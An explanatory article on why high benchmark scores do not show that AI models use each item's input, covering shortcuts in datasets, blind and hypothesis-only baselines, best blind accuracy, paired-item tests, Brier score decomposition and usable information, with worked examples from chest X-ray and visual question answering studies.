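# High benchmark accuracy without use of the individual input

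## What an overall score measures, and what it means to use the input

Researchers usually judge an AI model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In many benchmarks, each question comes with an input that the model is supposed to examine before answering, such as a photograph, a passage of text, a scan or one person's record. A model can score well even when its answers hardly depend on this input, so a high score alone does not show that the model used it.

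Suppose a tester asks a model whether each of many patients' chest X-rays shows pneumonia, and the model says yes every time. If every patient has pneumonia, the model scores 100%. If half of them do, it scores 50%, though its behaviour is the same. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) reports a similar case. A medical model called LLaVA-Med-7B received the radiographs and said yes to all 2,513 questions that it answered. One block of the test has 452 questions about findings that are present in every image, so always saying yes scores 100%. In another block, the right answer is yes for 650 questions and no for 750, so always saying yes scores 46%.

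### Definitions

An *instance* is one test item, consisting of a question and an input specific to that item. This *instance input*, here the radiograph, should determine the answer. The *overall score* is accuracy, error or correlation over the whole test set. A *constant prediction* is the same answer to every instance of a question regardless of the input, as with LLaVA-Med-7B. A model *uses the input*, or is *grounded* in it, when its answer depends on the relevant evidence in the instance input and changes correctly when that evidence changes.

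The word "relevant" matters in that last definition. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, recount the case of a classifier that detected pneumonia well on scans from a number of hospitals and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and the hospital's pneumonia rate did most of the rest. Its answers did depend on the image. They depended on the wrong part of it. A *shortcut* is a pattern in the test set that predicts the answer without the evidence that the test is there to examine. It can sit in the wording of the question, in the frequencies of the answers or, as with the metal token, inside the input itself. (Geirhos and colleagues apply the word to the decision rule that exploits such a pattern. The mark of a shortcut, for them, is that it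 works on standard benchmarks and fails once conditions change.)

Input use is also a matter of degree. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. When three quarters of the image tokens, the units that carry picture information to the language part of the model, were randomly deleted, two of the models lost only about 3% in accuracy. With no image at all, every model tested fell to near chance. So these models need the picture, but apparently not much of it. The paper leaves open whether the remaining tokens carry the same information redundantly, whether a coarse impression is enough for these questions, or whether the models infer what is missing from patterns in language. The deletion may also have removed less information than it seems to, because the image encoder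 can mix information across tokens beforehand, although blacking out parts of the picture gave a similar result.

### Why the score and the use of the input do not fix each other

Write $f(q, x)$ for the model's answer to question $q$ with input $x$. Over $N$ instances with correct answers $y_i$, accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(q_i, x_i) = y_i],$$

the share of instances on which the answer is right. Every term pairs a question with its own input. Input use concerns $f(q_i, x')$, the answer to the same question had the input been a different one, and no such term appears in the sum. The score is an average over a population of items, whereas input use is a property of how one answer responds to one input. To learn about the response, a tester has to collect answers that the ordinary test never asks for.

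In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels therefore all solve the task, and no test on new pictures from the same source can tell them apart. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

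*Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025), a paper on how to score simulations, gives an even simpler example. Given random inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, $y = x$ and $y = -x$ produce the same distribution of outputs, although they respond to each input in opposite ways. A score that compares only distributions rates them as equal. Accuracy is stricter because it checks each answer against its own case, but it still checks each case only as given.

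Conversely, knowing that models use the input does not tell us how well they score. *TRACE* (2026) compares five audio models by attribution, a method that divides the credit for an answer among the parts of a recording. The share credited to the relevant sound was similar for all five, between 0.26 and 0.31, while their accuracies ranged from 55.0% to 78.4%. Changing an answer correctly after an edit is stronger evidence of input use than attribution, but no model did this for more than half of the edits that altered the right answer.

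A model's accuracy can rise while its use of the input falls. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues found that as they added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose, but it became less likely to change its answer when they replaced part of the input with unrelated material.

An overall score shows that a model used the input only if it is reliably above the best blind accuracy, the highest that any rule can reach on that test set without seeing the instance input. Even then, the model could have used a feature irrelevant to the task, such as a metal token in an X-ray. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure.

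### How the problem came to light

The early evidence came largely from image question answering. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in VQA, a widely used dataset. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%. The question writers could see the images, so they mostly asked about a clock tower when there was one. For most questions, Goyal and colleagues then collected a second, similar image with a different answer. The accuracy of the 2016 VQA challenge winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2% on this balanced set. Benchmarks can avoid this flaw. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a visual benchmark where models lose 34 to 61 points on the basic questions without the image.

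In 2018, two papers examined tests of reading. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier could often find the label from the hypothesis alone, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues. Negation words were associated with contradiction, and so was "cat", probably because so many of the pictures that the premises described showed dogs. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) found that models could solve parts of several comprehension tests from the question alone or the passage alone, though this worked much less well on two of the tests, SQuAD and CNN. *Hypothesis-only Biases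 in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that data written by language models also contains clues to the label in the hypothesis.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The existence of a shortcut in a test doesn't show that the models that do well on the test use it. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that inference models rely heavily on the clues, because the models did far better on items that the premise-blind classifier had solved. But the best of those models also got 72.7% of the remaining items right on the main dataset, which is hard to explain if it ignored the premise. People often conflate at least three claims: that a test has a shortcut, that a model uses the shortcut, and that the model ignores the rest of the input.

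1. Some rule can solve much of the test set without the instance input.
2. This particular model can answer without the instance input.
3. This particular model does not use the instance input when it has it.

Whether a blind rule can solve the test is a fact about the data, and it can be shown by scoring a model that never receives the input. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that their text-only probe "audits the data, not a model". In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result seriously undermines the benchmark as a measure of visual skill, but it doesn't show how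 any of the multimodal models earned its own score.

Testers remove the input to find out whether a model can answer without it. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models of 2025, which kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. A model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is available, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim that models never use images. Elazar and colleagues add that a model with half its input missing is in a situation unlike its training. Its answer may reflect that difference and be weak evidence of how much the model ordinarily relies on the missing half.

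Showing that a model ignores an input it has received requires changing that input while keeping the question fixed, either by swapping in another case's input or by editing the original. Measurements inside the model can add evidence. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the original inputs in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compare the model to a student who learns from exercises full of giveaways. A student who can't see the context has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly. To test this, they picked 600 items that a simple model, or one given only part of the input, had got right, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the full, flawed data got between 75% and 90% of the edited items right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but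 only 42% for the eighth, from neutral to entailment.

"They don't" is a strong title for results from one type of model on two related datasets. Elazar and colleagues later covered ten datasets and found more mixed results, with reliance on partial input varying by task and dataset. Still, when a model that can't see the input scores well, it shows that a model with access to the input *might* be ignoring it.

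The chest X-ray audit found both kinds of mismatch between answering without the image and ignoring it when it is present. Qwen3-VL-32B still reproduced 64% of its correct answers without any radiograph, yet it changed about half of them when Lotfinia and colleagues substituted a radiograph for which the opposite answer was right. Gemma-4-26B looked very good without the image because it declined every question about whether a finding was present, but it kept nearly half of its correct answers when given the opposite radiograph. The removal test alone would have led to a quite different ranking of the two systems.

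### Hallucination, memorised items and instability

Failure to use the input overlaps with hallucination, a better-known problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as "plausible yet incorrect statements". A model that answers yes to every pneumonia question is correct about every patient who has pneumonia, so most of its answers may not be hallucinations under this definition. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey, uses a wider definition that includes content unsupported by external evidence, which could cover a correct yes given without using the image. Under either definition, counting errors does not detect correct answers that don't depend on the image. Asadi and colleagues found models that described images they had not been given, and they stress that the resulting answer can be correct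 and its reasoning coherent.

Memorisation is one of several causes of blind success. A model may have seen the test item during training and stored the answer. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a check for this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software. The experimenters gave each model only an item's identifier and a few fragments of the problem description, without the code, and recorded whether it could identify the affected files, the logic of the repair or the patch.

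But a model can answer without the input even if it has never seen the item before. Brown and colleagues point out that general knowledge of appliances is enough to answer "How tall is the refrigerator?", and that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, have the answer 2. Keeping a test set private would prevent memorisation, but models could still use both of these shortcuts.

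Instability is nearly the reverse problem, in which a model's answers change for no good reason. *CrossProjection* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about buildings, gave each model the same 96 inputs twice. Terra got 46 right each time, but ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces part of the variation to an irrelevant cause, the current date in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a user's question). With the date held fixed, the model gave identical outputs in repeated runs.

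A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the input until the tester knows how many answers would have changed anyway. In the chest X-ray audit, Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new radiograph had a different correct answer, and 13.6% when it had the same one.

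## The arithmetic of scoring well without the input

### Best blind accuracy

A rule that cannot see the instance input has only the question to go on, so it can do no better than give each question its most common answer. Let $w_q$ be the share of test items that ask question $q$, and let $p(y \mid q)$ be the share of those items whose correct answer is $y$. A blind rule that answers $g(q)$ has accuracy $\sum_q w_q\, p(g(q) \mid q)$, and no choice of $g$ can push this above

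$$B = \sum_q w_q \max_y p(y \mid q).$$

$B$ is the best blind accuracy. Choosing at random among several answers to the same question doesn't raise expected accuracy, because the expected accuracy is a weighted average of the answers' shares, which can't exceed the largest share.

Evaluators often compare a score with chance, the accuracy of picking an option at random. This is usually too low a bar. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that accuracy without the video was 6.2 to 27.6 points above chance on six video benchmarks. When the experimenters also removed the question, leaving only the answer options, accuracy fell to roughly chance on all six.

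$B$ can also vary widely between parts of the same benchmark. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial and physical reasoning about images, computes the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer at each position in a series of questions. This baseline was 27.5% for the fourth question and 41.4% for the fifth, which was meant to be harder but had fewer possible answers. Every model tested scored higher on the fifth question, and the scores followed the intended order of difficulty only after they were corrected for the baseline.

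Models sometimes give the same answer to every item when they lack the input. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models without images answered 0 to every item of one task and 3 to every item of another. They scored 51% and 43%, respectively, so the best possible accuracy without images is at least that high on each task.

The formula for $B$ only makes sense if questions recur. If every item has its own question, the most common answer to each question is the correct one, and $B$ is 100%, which a rule could reach by memorising the answer key. In that case, the evaluator has to group similar questions. Merging groups can lower $B$ but never raise it, so a coarse grouping may understate what a blind rule could achieve. Very small groups can overstate it. If yes and no are equally likely and each question appears only twice, the most common answer covers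 75% of the items on average, even though the questions contain no clue to the answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items. Of these, 600 ask question A, for which the right answer is yes 90% of the time, and 400 ask question B, for which it is yes 30% of the time. The answer key therefore contains 540 yeses and 60 noes for A, and 120 yeses and 280 noes for B. Flipping a coin scores about 50%, and always answering yes scores 66%. The best blind rule answers yes to A and no to B, which gives

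$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 82\%.$$

A model that uses the input and is right 85% of the time in every class (yes and no cases for both questions) would score 85%, only three percentage points more than a rule that ignores the input.

An evaluator can tell the two apart by pairing each of the 180 items that have the rarer answer to their question with a different item that asks the same question and has the opposite answer. The blind rule gives both items in a pair the same answer, so it always gets one right and one wrong, and its pair accuracy is 0%. The model that reads the input gets both right in $0.85 \times 0.85$, or about 72%, of pairs if its errors are independent.

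Two more models show that accuracy is only loosely connected to input use. The first follows the blind rule on all items except 30 rare-answer ones, where it reads the input and answers correctly. It also scores 85%, but gets only 30 of the 180 pairs right.

The second model reads the input as accurately as the 85% model and also uses how often each answer occurs. Among the A items it reads as no, the expected counts are 51 real noes and 81 misread yeses. Yes is still more likely to be correct, so the model answers yes to every A item, whatever the input. It gets 540 of these and 340 of the B items right, for a total of 88%. This is the highest score of the four, but the model gets no A pair right.

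| Model | Items right, out of 1,000 | Rare-answer items right, out of 180 | Opposite-answer pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best blind rule | 820 | 0 | 0% |
| Blind except on 30 items | 850 | 30 | 17% |
| Reads the input | 850 | 153 | 72% |
| Reads the input and knows the answer frequencies | 880 | 102 | 48% |

So a model trained only for accuracy on a skewed test may score higher by ignoring the input and always giving the most common answer. This happens whenever that answer is correct more often than the answers the model would produce from the input.

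### What a score does prove

Accuracy reliably above $B$ proves some use of the input, but the amount that it proves can be very small.

For yes-or-no questions, counting errors gives the exact guarantee. With $N$ items and the matching above, there are $N(1-B)$ pairs. A model with accuracy $A$ makes $N(1-A)$ errors, and each error spoils at most one pair. At least $N(A-B)$ pairs therefore remain entirely right, which as a share of all pairs is

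$$\frac{A-B}{1-B}.$$

In the example this is $0.03/0.18$, or 17%. The second model in the table meets this bound exactly, so 17% is the most that a score of 85% on that test guarantees.

If a test consists entirely of opposite-answer pairs, each question has equally many yes and no answers, and $B$ is 50%. The guarantee becomes $2a-1$ for accuracy $a$, so the same 85% now implies that both answers are right in at least 70% of pairs.

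There is another way to derive this bound, which shows what accuracy on such pairs actually measures. Let $R$ be the share of pairs with both answers right and $D$ the share with both wrong. In all other pairs exactly one answer is right. Average accuracy is then $a = R + (1-R-D)/2$, which rearranges to

$$R - D = 2a - 1.$$

Since $D$ can't be negative, $R$ is at least $2a-1$. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, derive the identity behind this bound for pairs of differently worded problems that share a correct answer. The algebra depends only on which answers are right, so it also applies to opposite-answer pairs. In those pairs, one right and one wrong answer means the model gave both members the same answer. $R$ is the share of pairs in which its answer changed correctly, and $D$ is the share in which it changed the wrong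 way round. Accuracy determines only the difference between $R$ and $D$.

A score of 50% could therefore come from a model that never changes its answer ($R = D = 0$) or from one that guesses at random ($R = D = 25\%$). *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 48 pairs of images, where the same claim about left and right was true of one image and false of the other. LLaVA scored between 49.7% and 50.3% with each of four prompt formats, which fits either explanation. Qwen3 reached 73% with its best format, so it must have got both images right in at least 46% of pairs.

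Pair accuracy can fall anywhere within the range that average accuracy allows. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-4.1 two versions of ordering problems with 1,024 names. Its average accuracy was 73.1%, so its pair accuracy had to be between 46.2% and 73.1%. The measured value was 56.8%, while independent errors would have given about 53%.

A blind model's pair accuracy is zero only if it answers deterministically. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its proof that a model whose answers are independent of the image gets no answer-changing pair right. A blind model that randomly answers yes with probability $p$ gets $p(1-p)$ of yes-or-no pairs right on average, up to 25%.

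### Balanced accuracy and the Brier score

Researchers often use balanced accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. It averages the accuracy on the yeses and the accuracy on the noes, so always answering yes scores 50%. But this correction fails when the evaluator pools different questions. In the worked example, the blind rule gets 540 of the 660 yeses and 280 of the 340 noes right, or 82% of each, so its balanced accuracy over the whole test is also 82%. It drops to 50% only when the evaluator calculates it separately for each question.

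Probability forecasts run into the same difficulty. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose that $n_k$ of the $N$ items receive the forecast $f_k$, that the event happens in a share $o_k$ of those items, and that its overall frequency, the base rate, is $\bar{o}$. Then the Brier score is

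$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter derivation. Take the original forecasts $p$, a recalibrated version $q$ in which each $f_k$ becomes $o_k$, and a reference forecast $r$ that is always $\bar{o}$. Writing $S$ for the Brier score,

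$$S(p) = [S(p) - S(q)] - [S(r) - S(q)] + S(r),$$

which is trivially true because the extra terms cancel. The three parts are the three terms above. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so zero is ideal. Resolution is the gain from separating cases with different outcomes. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that it equals the variance of the recalibrated forecasts.

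A constant forecast at the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is zero because it has no variance. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, makes the same point about weather forecasting, where the long-run frequency of rain is always a reliable forecast but not a very informative one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to confidence scores. A constant confidence score can have zero calibration error, although it can't distinguish questions the model answers reliably from those it answers by chance.

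The Brier score of a constant forecast can look excellent. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a paper on the spread of new words, forecasts whether a word appears in a given community and year. The word appears in 90.2% of cases, so always forecasting 0.902 gives a Brier score of 0.088. Always forecasting 0.5 would give 0.25.

An informative forecast and an uninformative one can get the same Brier score. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. A constant forecast at the base rate had a Brier score of 0.16, and so did a small classifier that reads the language model's internal state. The classifier ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about seven times in eight. It had the highest resolution of all the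 methods, 0.064, but its poor calibration cancelled the benefit. Asking the language model to state its confidence gave a slightly better Brier score, 0.15, with a resolution of only 0.012. Recalibration could fix the classifier's scores but can't add information to the stated confidences.

High resolution doesn't prove that a forecaster uses the input either. In the worked example, a blind forecaster can give 0.9 for every A item and 0.3 for every B item. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.138, compared with 0.224 for a constant 0.66. The difference, 0.086, counts as resolution, and all of it comes from knowing which question is being asked. Siegert warns that the overall base rate is often a poor reference forecast. He is writing about weather with trends and seasons, but a test with several questions also needs a better reference. If the reference is each question's own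 base rate, the blind forecaster's resolution is zero.

### Correlation between and within questions

When the answers are numbers, such as ratings in a survey, researchers often pool all people and all questions and correlate the predictions with the actual responses. The variance of the responses has two parts, the differences between the questions' average answers and the differences between people who answer the same question. Suppose 64% of it lies between questions, and a predictor gives everyone the average answer to each question. The covariance of its predictions with the responses equals the between-question variance, so the correlation is

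$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b\,\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8,$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-question variance and $\sigma^2$ the total. A correlation of 0.8 would impress most readers, but the predictions contain no information about any individual.

More generally, let $\eta_y$ and $\eta_p$ be the between-question shares of the variance in the responses and in the predictions. Then

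$$r = \sqrt{\eta_y \eta_p}\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta_y)(1-\eta_p)}\; r_w,$$

where $r_b$ is the correlation of the question averages and $r_w$ the correlation within questions. Consider a second predictor that gets the question averages exactly right and also varies its predictions from person to person as much as real people vary, so that $\eta_p$ is 0.64 too. It needs a within-question correlation of 0.44 merely to match the first predictor's 0.8. With a within-question correlation of 0.3 it scores 0.75, less than the predictor that knows nothing about individuals.

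In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a language model's average answers to 133 survey items correlate at 0.774 with people's average answers. This between-question correlation doesn't measure how well the model predicts individuals, because averaging removes the differences between them. The model's error on each item also correlates at 0.709 with the error of a predictor that gives everyone the human average for that item. This suggests that the model behaves rather like that predictor, although the errors could also correlate because items on which people disagree widely are hard for almost any predictor.

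A correlation calculated separately for each person can still be high when the predictions contain no information about that person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular people, reports correlations across people for each item and correlations across items for each person. One set of predictions used for everybody can do well on the correlations across items if nearly everyone gives much higher answers to some items than to others. Of the two, the correlation across people is the test for information about individuals.

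For almost any metric, an evaluator can score a reference prediction that ignores the individual case and subtract that score from the model's. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for predictions of how cells respond to changes in gene activity, using the average response in the training data as the reference. Its best-documented gain was 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18).

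### What the input adds, in bits

Information theory offers a measure of how much the input could contribute. The entropy $H(Y \mid Q)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer $Y$ for someone who knows only the question $Q$, and $H(Y \mid Q, X)$ is what remains once they also know the input $X$. The *conditional mutual information* is the difference,

$$I(Y; X \mid Q) = H(Y \mid Q) - H(Y \mid Q, X).$$

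The information that the input adds about the answer, given the question, is zero exactly when the input doesn't help someone who already knows the question. In the worked example, the question alone leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty per item. A reading of the input that is right 85% of the time reduces this to 0.41 bits, so it contributes 0.22 bits.

For question A alone, the reading contributes 0.15 bits, even though the most accurate rule ignores it there. Accuracy counts only the final answer, and the reading is never strong enough to change that answer, but it does improve the probabilities. The logarithmic score reflects this improvement because it penalises a forecast by $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score, meaning one that a forecaster can optimise only by reporting their true probabilities, splits into the same three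 parts as the Brier score. For the logarithmic score, resolution relative to each question's own base rate is the conditional mutual information between the forecast and the answer.

This gives a second test for input use. No blind forecaster can have an expected logarithmic penalty below $H(Y \mid Q)$, so a model that reliably does better must be using the input. The test can detect input use when accuracy does not, as with question A, but it requires the model's probabilities, and poor calibration can hide input use.

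Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited ability. An encrypted scan contains as much information about the patient as the original for anyone who could break the code, but it is useless to a model that can't. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, for example all the models that one can obtain by fine-tuning a certain network. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the lowest expected logarithmic penalty that any member of the family can achieve. Applied to what an input adds to a question, the usable information is

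$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Q) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Q, X).$$

Decrypting the scan would increase this quantity, even though processing an input can never increase its mutual information with the answer. A researcher can estimate this quantity by training one model on the questions alone and another on the questions with their inputs, then comparing their average penalties on held-out items.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) extends the idea to single items by comparing the probabilities that the two trained models give to the correct answer. In the worked example, a correct reading of an A item raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.98 if the answer is yes, a gain of 0.12 bits, and from 0.10 to 0.39 if the answer is no, a gain of 1.95 bits. A misread item has a negative value. The input therefore makes its largest contributions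 on items with rare answers, which count least in an overall score.

Usable information measures what a family of models can extract from a dataset's inputs when trained on that dataset. A particular deployed model may extract much less.

### Why a larger test set does not remove the ambiguity

An accuracy of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points with 1,000 items and 0.2 points with 100,000. The larger test can therefore give much stronger evidence that a model has beaten a best blind accuracy of 82%. But its accuracy score still wouldn't distinguish between the two models in the table that score 85%, even though one gets 17% of pairs right and the other gets 72%.

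Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, formally separate these two kinds of doubt. They fix a classifier's results on original images and on altered versions, then ask what could be true if nobody had recorded which result belonged to which image. The width of the range of possibilities, they write, measures "ambiguity for fixed records, not sampling uncertainty". If a classifier gets 85% of the originals and 85% of the altered versions right, the share of images it gets right in both versions could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, whether there are a hundred images or a million.

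An evaluator who still has the individual answers can reduce the ambiguity without collecting more data. Splitting the results by question and correct answer separates the two 85% models, because one gets 85% of the rare-answer items right and the other gets 17%. Splitting doesn't help with a shortcut inside the input, such as the hospital's metal token on an X-ray, because a model that detects only the token can do well on both classes. More scans from the same hospitals wouldn't help either, because they would contain the same tokens.

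## Competitors that never receive the input

Few questions recur word for word in most benchmarks, so the formula for the best blind accuracy, $B$, is of little direct use. An evaluator can instead remove the instance inputs and train a model to predict the answers from the questions alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure: the evaluator chooses which part of each item to give the model, deletes the rest from the training and test items, trains a new model from scratch, and scores it on the test items. A model built this way is a *blind competitor* to the models that receive the whole item.

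A blind competitor's score is the accuracy of one particular blind rule, so it can't exceed $B$ except through sampling error. It can be much lower if the competitor is a weak learner. Without the premise, Gururangan and colleagues reached 53.9% in 2018 on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and Elazar and colleagues reached 61.7% in 2023 with a larger pretrained model. A full model scoring 58% would have beaten the first competitor but not the second, and it might not have used the premise at all. Beating a blind competitor therefore proves input use only if the competitor is close to the best possible blind rule, which nobody can check directly.

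A competitor doesn't have to be a trained model, and in biology and survey research it is usually the average response. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines tests in which an AI system reads the log of an agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In one benchmark, replaying the run confirms a decisive step for only 11.1% of the failures. Where confirmed steps are rare, the labelled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that names the last step every time is almost always right. When the researchers kept only failures with a confirmed step, the best accuracy from position alone fell to near chance.

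### Hypothesis-only baselines

In natural language inference, the premise is the instance input and the hypothesis takes the place of the question. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses in ten datasets. On SNLI, the largest, it scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On SPR, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published model given both sentences (80.6%).

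Some of this accuracy may come from ordinary knowledge of the world. In one SPR hypothesis, for example, a judge was aware of a dismissal, which a reader can guess without a premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, and worry more about accidental regularities in the data.

The competitor was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets and equally accurate on the other four, which were also the smallest, with about 10,000 items or fewer. Those four may contain no clues, or the network may have had too little data to find any.

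Gururangan and colleagues used a much simpler classifier, which uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, and still got 67.0% on SNLI. They traced some of the clues to the instructions for the crowd workers, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that follows from a premise about two dogs running through a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with entailment. Length was another clue. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, probably because workers made a sentence neutral by adding a purpose or some other detail.

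The difference between a full model's score and the blind score equals gains minus losses, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes for a similar comparison. Gains are the items that only the full model gets right, and losses are those that only the blind one gets right. Treating the difference as the contribution of the premise therefore hides the losses. The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5% on SNLI, 19.5 points above the blind classifier. It got right 72.7% of the items the blind classifier got wrong, a gain of 24 points, and missed 6.6% of the items the blind classifier got right, a loss of about 4.4 points.

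### The super-guesser

Asadi and colleagues built a text-only model, the "super-guesser", that beat frontier models and radiologists on chest X-ray questions without seeing the images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the base model is unlikely to have memorised the questions before fine-tuning.

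The comparison was unequal because the super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions with the same answer patterns, and the radiologists presumably were not. The radiologists surely looked at the X-rays and still scored lower, so scoring below a competitor that never sees the input doesn't prove that a test-taker ignored it.

The best blind accuracy on ReXVQA is higher than the radiologists', so outscoring them on this benchmark doesn't show that a model can read an X-ray. Asking the super-guesser for explanations wouldn't have exposed it either, because some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

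### Training on the test set

Many benchmarks consist of test items only, which leaves nothing to train a competitor on. Brown and colleagues get around this by training it on the test items themselves, with cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model, here Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any images or video.
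3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the held-out one.

Every question then has a score from a model that didn't train on it. For multiple-choice questions, this *bias score*, $s(x)$, is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The average score estimates how much of the benchmark can be solved blind. For multiple-choice questions, this average is also the expected accuracy of sampling each answer from the model's probabilities, so it is a lower estimate of $B$.

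Comparing the result with the same model's score before fine-tuning separates the accuracy the model already had from what it gained by training on the other test items.

| Benchmark | Blind score before | Blind score after | Gain, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
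| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42. In VSI-Bench, dishwashers average 90 cm in their longest dimension with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can learn the answer from other dishwashers.

Running a model without images or fine-tuning would have missed much of this. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), whose designers selected questions that need the image. Fine-tuning raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. However, a small gain from fine-tuning doesn't show that a benchmark requires vision. The competitor learned almost nothing from MMMU's test items, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3%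 of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, apparently from general knowledge.

Several questions can concern the same room, and if they fall into different parts of the data, the competitor may learn facts about that room rather than general patterns. Keeping all questions about a scene together reduced the VSI-Bench gain only slightly, to 17.0 points. The CV-Bench figure is less certain because reruns gave values from about 13 to 18.

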